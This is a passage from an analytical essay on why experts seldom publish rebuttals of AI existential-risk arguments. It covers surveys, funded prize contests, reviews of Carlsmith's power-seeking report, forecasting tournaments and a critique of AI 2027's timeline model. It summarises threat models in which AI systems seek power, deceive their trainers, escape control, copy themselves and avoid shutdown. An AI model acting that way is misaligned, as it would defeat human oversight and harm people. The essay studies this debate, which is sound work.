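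People, especially professors, are reluctant to write "I could not answer it", so sceptics' own explanations would look much the same if inability were the real reason. These explanations may also omit waiting for someone else to reply, since people can wait without realising it, as Darley and Latané's students seem to have done. Even "I don't have time" is hard to interpret. AI Impacts notes that someone who says this about a survey might have found the time if they were more worried about AI. Someone who says it about a rebuttal might find the reward too low, or might be politely avoiding an argument they can't answer.

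People who decline surveys may also differ from those who respond. AI Impacts sent the December 2024 round to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. In 2023 it tried to limit the problem by paying respondents and not mentioning risk in the invitation, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. In Field's survey, 87 of the 111 reached the final third. In 2024 AI Impacts also gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could say why, but only 12 did so. Among the reasons two of them gave were that such research would support campaigns to slow AI down and that it would draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones.

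That link appears to be the closest anyone has come to asking sceptics directly, but it asked about a survey, not a rebuttal. A better survey would start by testing what people know. Respondents could pick the correct statement of premise 2 from several similar ones, then say which premise fails and why. Reviewers from both sides could grade those answers without knowing who wrote them. The survey would also ask whether respondents had ever started a detailed reply, submitted one or had one rejected, and whether they could name an existing rebuttal they thought succeeded. Finally, it would ask whether they would write one if they knew no colleague would, and whether they would do so for a stated fee.

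Because people may not know how they would behave, the survey could also include a small experiment. Researchers could tell a random half of the sceptics how few of their colleagues had said they were planning a reply, then invite all the sceptics to submit a two-page outline of one. If sceptics stay silent because they are waiting for someone else to reply, the informed half should submit more outlines. But people in laboratory experiments volunteer more when they expect others to do so, which suggests the informed half would submit fewer.

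Survey researchers use a method called a list experiment to estimate how many people would give an embarrassing answer. Half of the respondents see four ordinary reasons for not writing a rebuttal and report only how many apply to them. The other half see the same four and a fifth, "I am not sure that I could answer the argument". If the first group averages 1.8 reasons and the second 2.1, about 30% of the second group must have counted the fifth, although nobody can tell which people did. If 1,000 sceptics replied, 500 in each group, and their answers had a typical spread, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether the fifth reason is common or rare.

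## What happened when critics of AI risk arguments were paid

If experts stay silent because replying brings them little reward, paying them should produce strong rebuttals, but if nobody has a sound rebuttal, it should produce only failed attempts. Since 2022, organisations that take AI risk seriously have run contests with cash prizes for criticism and organised reviews and long debates between people who disagree. The largest offer came from a funder who wanted to find out whether experts simply weren't bothering to reply.

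### A prize of up to $1.5 million

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its views on AI. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, wrote that people sometimes call speculation about AI foolish and say that experts could easily explain its errors but "can't be bothered to seriously engage". He hoped the prizes would test this theory, which is close to the low-reward explanation.

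The fund estimated that if someone developed artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential because it lost control of AI. AGI here means, roughly, AI that can do any human job at least as cheaply as a person. The fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved the 15% estimate down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%. It also offered $200,000 for a critique good enough to become the standard one, even if it didn't move the estimate that far.

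A critic could therefore win without refuting the whole argument. Suppose the 15% came from multiplying the probabilities of several premises, one of which was 40%. Persuading the fund to lower that probability to 18% would have brought the total below 7%.

The less interested expert in the earlier example spends 150 more hours writing a rebuttal than she gets back. At $100 an hour, she needs $15,000 to make up the difference. A 3% chance of winning $500,000 is worth that much on average, so the offer should have tempted even experts who thought they would probably lose.

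But FTX collapsed in November, about seven weeks into a contest planned to last three months. The fund's team resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid. So the most generous test of the low-reward explanation ended without a result.

The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page still shows posts that people tagged for the prize. They include Grace's premise-by-premise list, which is one of the thirteen critiques discussed earlier, and an essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who doubt that AI will take over the world by out-planning everyone. Grace was already known for thinking about weak points in the argument, so the money may have affected when she published more than whether she did.

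Before the collapse, a reader of Beckstead's announcement had asked others to predict why the contest might fail to change the fund's views. One answered that three months was enough for people who already had a counterargument, but too short to develop a new one. Others complained that the fund didn't promise to read every entry, and that its reading list and style would put off outsiders. Several said they couldn't tell which of the fund's beliefs they needed to attack. Any of these problems could deter an able critic, even with a very large prize on offer.

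One reader also argued that the fund had shown little sign that criticism could change its views. Economists had reviewed an earlier report on whether AI might cause explosive economic growth. Dietrich Vollrath put the chance at about zero because of limits on output and demand, and Ben Jones thought growth of 30% a year was very unlikely. The reader thought an expert would want to know why such reviews had changed so little before writing another review. A respondent defending the report said that the reviews were more positive overall than the reader's quotations suggested, and that he had explained in his responses why he still disagreed.

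### Two contests that paid out

The effective altruism community had already held a contest that summer for criticism of its ideas and organisations. According to *Announcing a contest* (2022), the organisers set aside $100,000. They awarded $120,000 to 31 of 341 entries.

Few of the winners were about AI. The main exception, which won $20,000, was Jennifer Lin's review of Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, a widely used forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra's forecast relies on comparisons with the amount of computation brains perform and the amount evolution needed to produce them. Lin questioned whether the AI designs of 2022 would reach human-level ability just by becoming larger. She also pointed out that nobody knew how to describe a set of designs that was small enough to search but sure to contain one that works. The judges thought these objections were central,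 but wanted more help for readers who had to make decisions anyway. Her review weakens one case for expecting advanced AI soon, but doesn't show that such AI would be safe.

Thorstad won $1,000 for a paper in which he argued that people who think humanity faces high risks may have less reason than they suppose to value reducing those risks. The judges were so impressed by a reader's reply to him that they gave the reader $1,000 too.

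Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving and a major funder of work on AI risk, then took up the Future Fund's idea. Open Philanthropy (2022) explained that many people had already put a lot of work into entries for the cancelled prize and that it didn't want their effort to go to waste. Its contest opened in March 2023 and closed at the end of May. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports that it received 135 entries. The six winners shared $225,000:

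| Winner | Prize | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Interest rates show that markets don't expect AGI within 30 years |
| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly outgrow its training |
| David Wheaton | $37,500 | AI systems are very unlikely to end up deceiving their trainers by default |
| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Comparisons with past events give a starting estimate of the risk |
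| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | AI trained to imitate people is probably safe |
| Alex Bates | $25,000 | Handling uncertainty properly makes the estimated risk lower |

All six were more sceptical of the risk than the judges. The first is also a good example of a critic taking a new approach. People would save less now if they expected AI to make them far richer soon, and less still if they expected it to kill them. In either case, lenders could charge higher interest. Long-term interest rates were low after inflation, so Halperin and colleagues concluded that either AGI was not near or financial markets were badly wrong.

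Both sides have that choice, because someone who believes AGI is near can say that the markets are wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had published a rebuttal along these lines. Below the forum copy of Schukraft's announcement, another reader doubted the link to interest rates, since investors excited by AI might supply more money and push rates down. A third defended the essay, arguing that the views of people with a lot of money at stake are some evidence, even if those people can be mistaken. The prize missed Mowshowitz's finished rebuttal because, he said, it had never occurred to him to enter it. He said he regretted that once he saw the essay win $50,000.

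The objections to Bates's entry were more technical. He combined survey answers using the geometric mean of odds, which gives less weight to a few very high estimates than an ordinary average does. For example, if one forecaster puts the risk at 50% and another at 1%, the ordinary average is 25.5%. If we instead convert both estimates to odds, take the square root of their product and convert back, we get about 9%. Some readers thought the ordinary average was the right one for measuring risk. Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, defended the geometric mean for combining forecasts but said Bates was wrong to treat the stages of the argument as independent.

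Cohen's entry concerns only one kind of system. He has argued elsewhere that advanced systems trained to maximise reward could be catastrophic, so his entry narrows the AI risk argument without rejecting it.

When a reader asked how much the contest had changed views at the foundation, Schukraft answered that staff opinions varied and that, even for the judges, he wouldn't interpret the winners as "collectively moving our views a ton". The judges had also rewarded some entries for clearly stating a conclusion that the judges themselves did not accept. Mowshowitz complained that this left readers unable to tell which arguments had convinced the judges, and he expected most of the effort on both sides to be wasted.

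The contest shows that a moderate amount of money can bring forth detailed criticism, but it shows less about experts who had never joined the debate. Pope already worked on AI alignment and later co-wrote one of the thirteen critiques, and Cohen was an AI safety researcher. Bates comes closest to an outsider attracted by a prize, since he described himself as relatively new to effective altruism when he won $25,000 in the 2022 contest for criticising a charity evaluator's calculations. It also takes much less money to get someone to finish an essay than to start one. Some entrants had already started writing for the much larger Future Fund prize, and Open Philanthropy (2023) hoped that its smaller prizes would encourage them to publish.

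The 2023 contest's $225,000 in prizes averaged about $1,670 for each of its 135 entries, which is 17 hours' pay at $100 an hour. The less interested expert, who needs $15,000, would have had to believe she had a 30% chance of winning a $50,000 first prize. Only six entries won anything, so an expert who couldn't tell how good hers was had about a 4% chance of winning any prize.

### Reviews of one long report

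Contest entrants had to guess which argument to attack, whereas Open Philanthropy solicited outside reviews of a particular text, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* A request to a named reviewer also leaves less room to wait for a colleague. Carlsmith breaks the argument into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation (65%).
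2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still seem worth using (40%).
4. Some systems will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

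Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Twelve reviewers agreed to publish their answers:

| Reviewer | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 | Main points |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Above 77% | AI will come sooner, and society will respond badly |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | AI will come sooner, and useful warnings may never arrive |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | The report underrates the problems caused by having many developers |
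| Ben Levinstein | 12% | People might hand power to AI voluntarily, but friendly systems might balance hostile ones |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | Developers may deploy systems because of bias, not calculation |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | People are somewhat more likely to avoid serious failures |
| David Wallace | 2% | AI will come later, and building it may require understanding its goals |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Early failures will lead people to correct the problem |
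| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | People can correct systems fairly easily if no single one dominates |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | It may be easy to select for systems that don't seek power |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Below 0.001% | The report separates accidents too sharply from human misuse |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | The report gives too little reason to expect systems to seek power |

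Seven of the twelve estimates were below Carlsmith's 5% and five were above it. Thorstad's was one in five million, mainly because he put premise 3 at 0.1% and premise 5 at 0.5%. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both, his estimate would have been about 0.7%. Readers can therefore trace much of his disagreement with Carlsmith to those two premises.

Sceptics who were asked directly could evidently say where they thought the argument failed. Their reviews also seem to have been easier to write than an independent rebuttal would have been, because the reviewers had a definite target and a form to fill in. But two reviewers stayed anonymous, and an economist who studies AI wrote a review but declined to have it published in the same format as the others. Payment or a polite request may not be enough for an expert who doesn't want to take a public position on the subject.

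In his review, Thorstad asked for more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would seek power and resources. He developed this objection at length in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), where he examines the leading defences of the claim and argues that none supports a version strong enough for the argument for AI risk to work. The paper appeared at least three and a half years after the review. Before it appeared, someone who looked only for a full rebuttal would not have known that he already had the outline of one.

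Good Judgment, a forecasting company, then recruited 21 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting shorter-term events, to review the same report. The Future Fund had started the project and Open Philanthropy paid for it after FTX collapsed. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, compares their final median answers with his own:

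| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Very damaging failures | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought the first three premises were more likely than Carlsmith did. They expected people to build the systems he describes and to find it hard to make them safe, but also to prevent or contain the damage. Their view is closer to Grace's doubt that a clever system could take over a whole society than to the common objection that advanced AI is far away.

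Multiplying the forecasters' median probabilities for the six premises gives about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when asked about the whole argument. Medians taken across different people need not multiply to the figure for the whole argument, and forecasters may also find it hard to judge each premise as if all the earlier ones were true.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, and he doubted that their record on short-term questions was strong evidence of how well they could forecast 2070. He had already expected many thoughtful people to give lower numbers, and he thought premise 6 was partly a question of ethics, on which forecasters have no special authority. But he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view, reasoning that if higher numbers would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him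 at least a little less so.

### Eighty hours of discussion

A reviewer writes only once, but people who disagree may need to answer each other many times. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to arrange such exchanges in a 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists estimated various risks and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. By the end, the median superforecaster saw about a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median AI specialist saw a 12% chance. Neither group had persuaded the other much. Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave the institute a separate $75,000 prize alongside its 2023 contest and called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its view of AI, ranking a set of low forecasts above any single critical essay.

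The participants may not have argued enough. Scott Alexander, who then put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, wondered in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* why superforecasters and experts differed so widely. He suggested that many participants were new to the arguments and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. One participant commented on Carlsmith's post that his group had hardly argued.

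The institute therefore ran a second project, on AI alone, in April and May 2023, with funding from Open Philanthropy. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Over eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to each other, talked on video calls and looked for events that could happen before 2030 and would change their minds.

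| | Sceptics | Concerned specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

It is unclear whether the sceptics caused the small fall in the concerned specialists' estimates. Six of these specialists lowered their estimates, and three of the six attributed the change to politicians and the public starting to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4.

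Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments probably doesn't explain why they still disagreed. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* pointed out that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position omitted the first point in that group's own summary, that survival requires many things to go right.

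The sceptics consistently based their low estimates on three beliefs: that the world usually changes slowly, that killing everyone would be difficult even for an advanced system, and that long chains of theoretical reasoning are a poor guide to the future. The last is an objection to the *kind* of argument, so it can't be turned into a rebuttal of premise 2 or premise 5. A sceptic who relies on it may have a good reason for doubt but no careful rebuttal to write, and paying her more would not give her one.

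The sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations instead. One of the most useful questions the groups found was whether, by 2030, evaluators would discover an AI system that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would reduce the disagreement between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The two sides could therefore watch the same events for years and still disagree almost as much.

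The sceptics' failure to convince the specialists in their 80 hours doesn't show that they had no good rebuttal. The same reasoning would imply that the specialists had no good argument, because they didn't convince the sceptics either. At most one group can be roughly right about the risk, so either people on at least one side heard better reasons than their own for weeks without accepting them, or the better reasons never came up.

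### A forecast that a critic took apart

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and three others published AI 2027, a scenario describing how AI might automate its own development within a few years and then escape control. They promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios and offered bounties for finding mistakes. The best-known detailed criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, came that June from a physicist who blogs as titotal. Nobody had commissioned it, and he had been writing sceptical posts about AI risk for years, so he would probably have done such work without a bounty.

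The critique concerns the model that predicts when AI will match the best human programmers. The model starts from the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, and assumes that this length keeps doubling. In one important version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes five months, the second takes four and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months. The predicted task length therefore becomes infinite at 50 months.

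Titotal objected that little justification was given for this curve and that it fitted past data badly. The curve also makes the prediction oddly insensitive to what AI can do today. If the target is tasks that take a person 1,000 hours, the model predicts that AI will reach it in about 36 months starting from 15-minute tasks, and in only about 42 months starting from 15-second tasks, which are sixty times shorter. If every doubling of task length took five months, the lower starting point would add some 30 months instead of six or seven.

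Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model, although he still thought progress would probably accelerate. In December 2025 the team published a replacement that put the full automation of programming about three years later than the old model had. The date moved mainly because the team assumed AI would speed up research less before that point, so the critique was not responsible for the whole change.

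Titotal made more progress with his opponents than most of the prizewinners did with theirs. He could run the code, change a number and show what happened, and people could check the result without sharing his general outlook. But a later date for advanced AI doesn't affect the argument about what happens after that date.

### Paying people to look for errors

Critics of effective altruist charities had a similar experience. In the 2022 contest, Joel McGuire and two colleagues won $1,000 for re-running the charity evaluator GiveWell's calculations on treating children for parasitic worms. They argued that GiveWell should assume the benefits fade over time. GiveWell agreed that this would make the treatment look less cost-effective, and noted that making the change earlier would have redirected $2–8 million in grants, which is more than all the other payments described here combined.

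Some researchers now apply this approach to whole fields. ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern that began in 2024, pays reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check an influential published paper, with a bonus based on the severity of the errors they find. The paper's authors also receive money if they cooperate. A reviewer who finds no errors still gets the basic fee, whereas a contest entrant may get nothing. But reviewers need data and code, so the programme depends on the authors' consent, and authors who fear what a reviewer may find can refuse.

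The Institute for Replication, founded by the economist Abel Brodeur, relies on academic credit instead. At its one-day "replication games", small teams re-run the analysis in a published paper, and participants become co-authors of a joint article. One such article covered 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. The teams reproduced the results of more than 85% of the papers with the original data and code. They found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of the papers, and about 70% of the results held up when they varied the analysis.

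Before the institute organised this work, few economists published checks of each other's papers, as the decline in comments showed. Many were able and willing to once a check took a day and earned them a publication, so the low reward explains much of the earlier silence in this field. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI risk arguments, because a team can't re-run an analysis to check the claim that a superintelligent system would resist correction. Teams could do similar checks on the parts of the case that use models or experiments, such as forecasts of how fast AI research can speed itself up.

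### Judges who already had a view

The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy had both spent large sums on AI risk before they asked for criticism, so an entrant could reasonably doubt that they would admit the money had been misspent. Beckstead anticipated this doubt and arranged for a panel of superforecasters to check the Future Fund's decisions. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly denied someone one of its largest prizes, it could recommend an award of at least $200,000. It could recommend this for at most one entrant on each of the fund's three questions. FTX collapsed before the panel could recommend any awards. To their credit, Open Philanthropy's judges did give money to people who disagreed with them. This doesn't show that the judges were persuaded, which would depend on how much evidence they felt they already had on the other side.

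Suppose an observer starts out 50% confident that some sceptic has a sound rebuttal. She thinks such a sceptic would have a 60% chance of entering a contest like these, and that the judges would then have a 50% chance of recognising the rebuttal as sound. A sound rebuttal, if one exists, therefore has a 30% chance of persuading the judges, and she assumes that nothing else would persuade them. When she hears that the judges were not much moved, her confidence should fall from 50% to about 41%. If the contest were so attractive and so fairly judged that both chances were 90%, the same news should lower her confidence to 16%.

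None of the contests held so far comes close to the second kind. The Future Fund's had enough money but lasted seven weeks, while Open Philanthropy's paid too little for an outsider to start from nothing. Neither offered a publication that a hiring committee would count, which is what a young machine learning researcher needs most. The interest-rate essay partly avoided this problem because it could become an academic economics paper, but a computer scientist with an objection to premise 4 has fewer places to publish it.

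A funder could run a better test by copying ERROR. It could pay a fee for each careful attempt, whatever the conclusion, choose experts who had never written about the subject, and give them a year and one agreed version of the argument. Judges trusted by both sides would then decide whether each attempt had identified a false or unsupported premise and answered the obvious replies. The judges wouldn't have to say how worried they were about AI. If they judged the work of thirty well-paid sceptics and found all of it inadequate, it would be much more plausible than it is now that the arguments go unanswered because critics can't rebut them.
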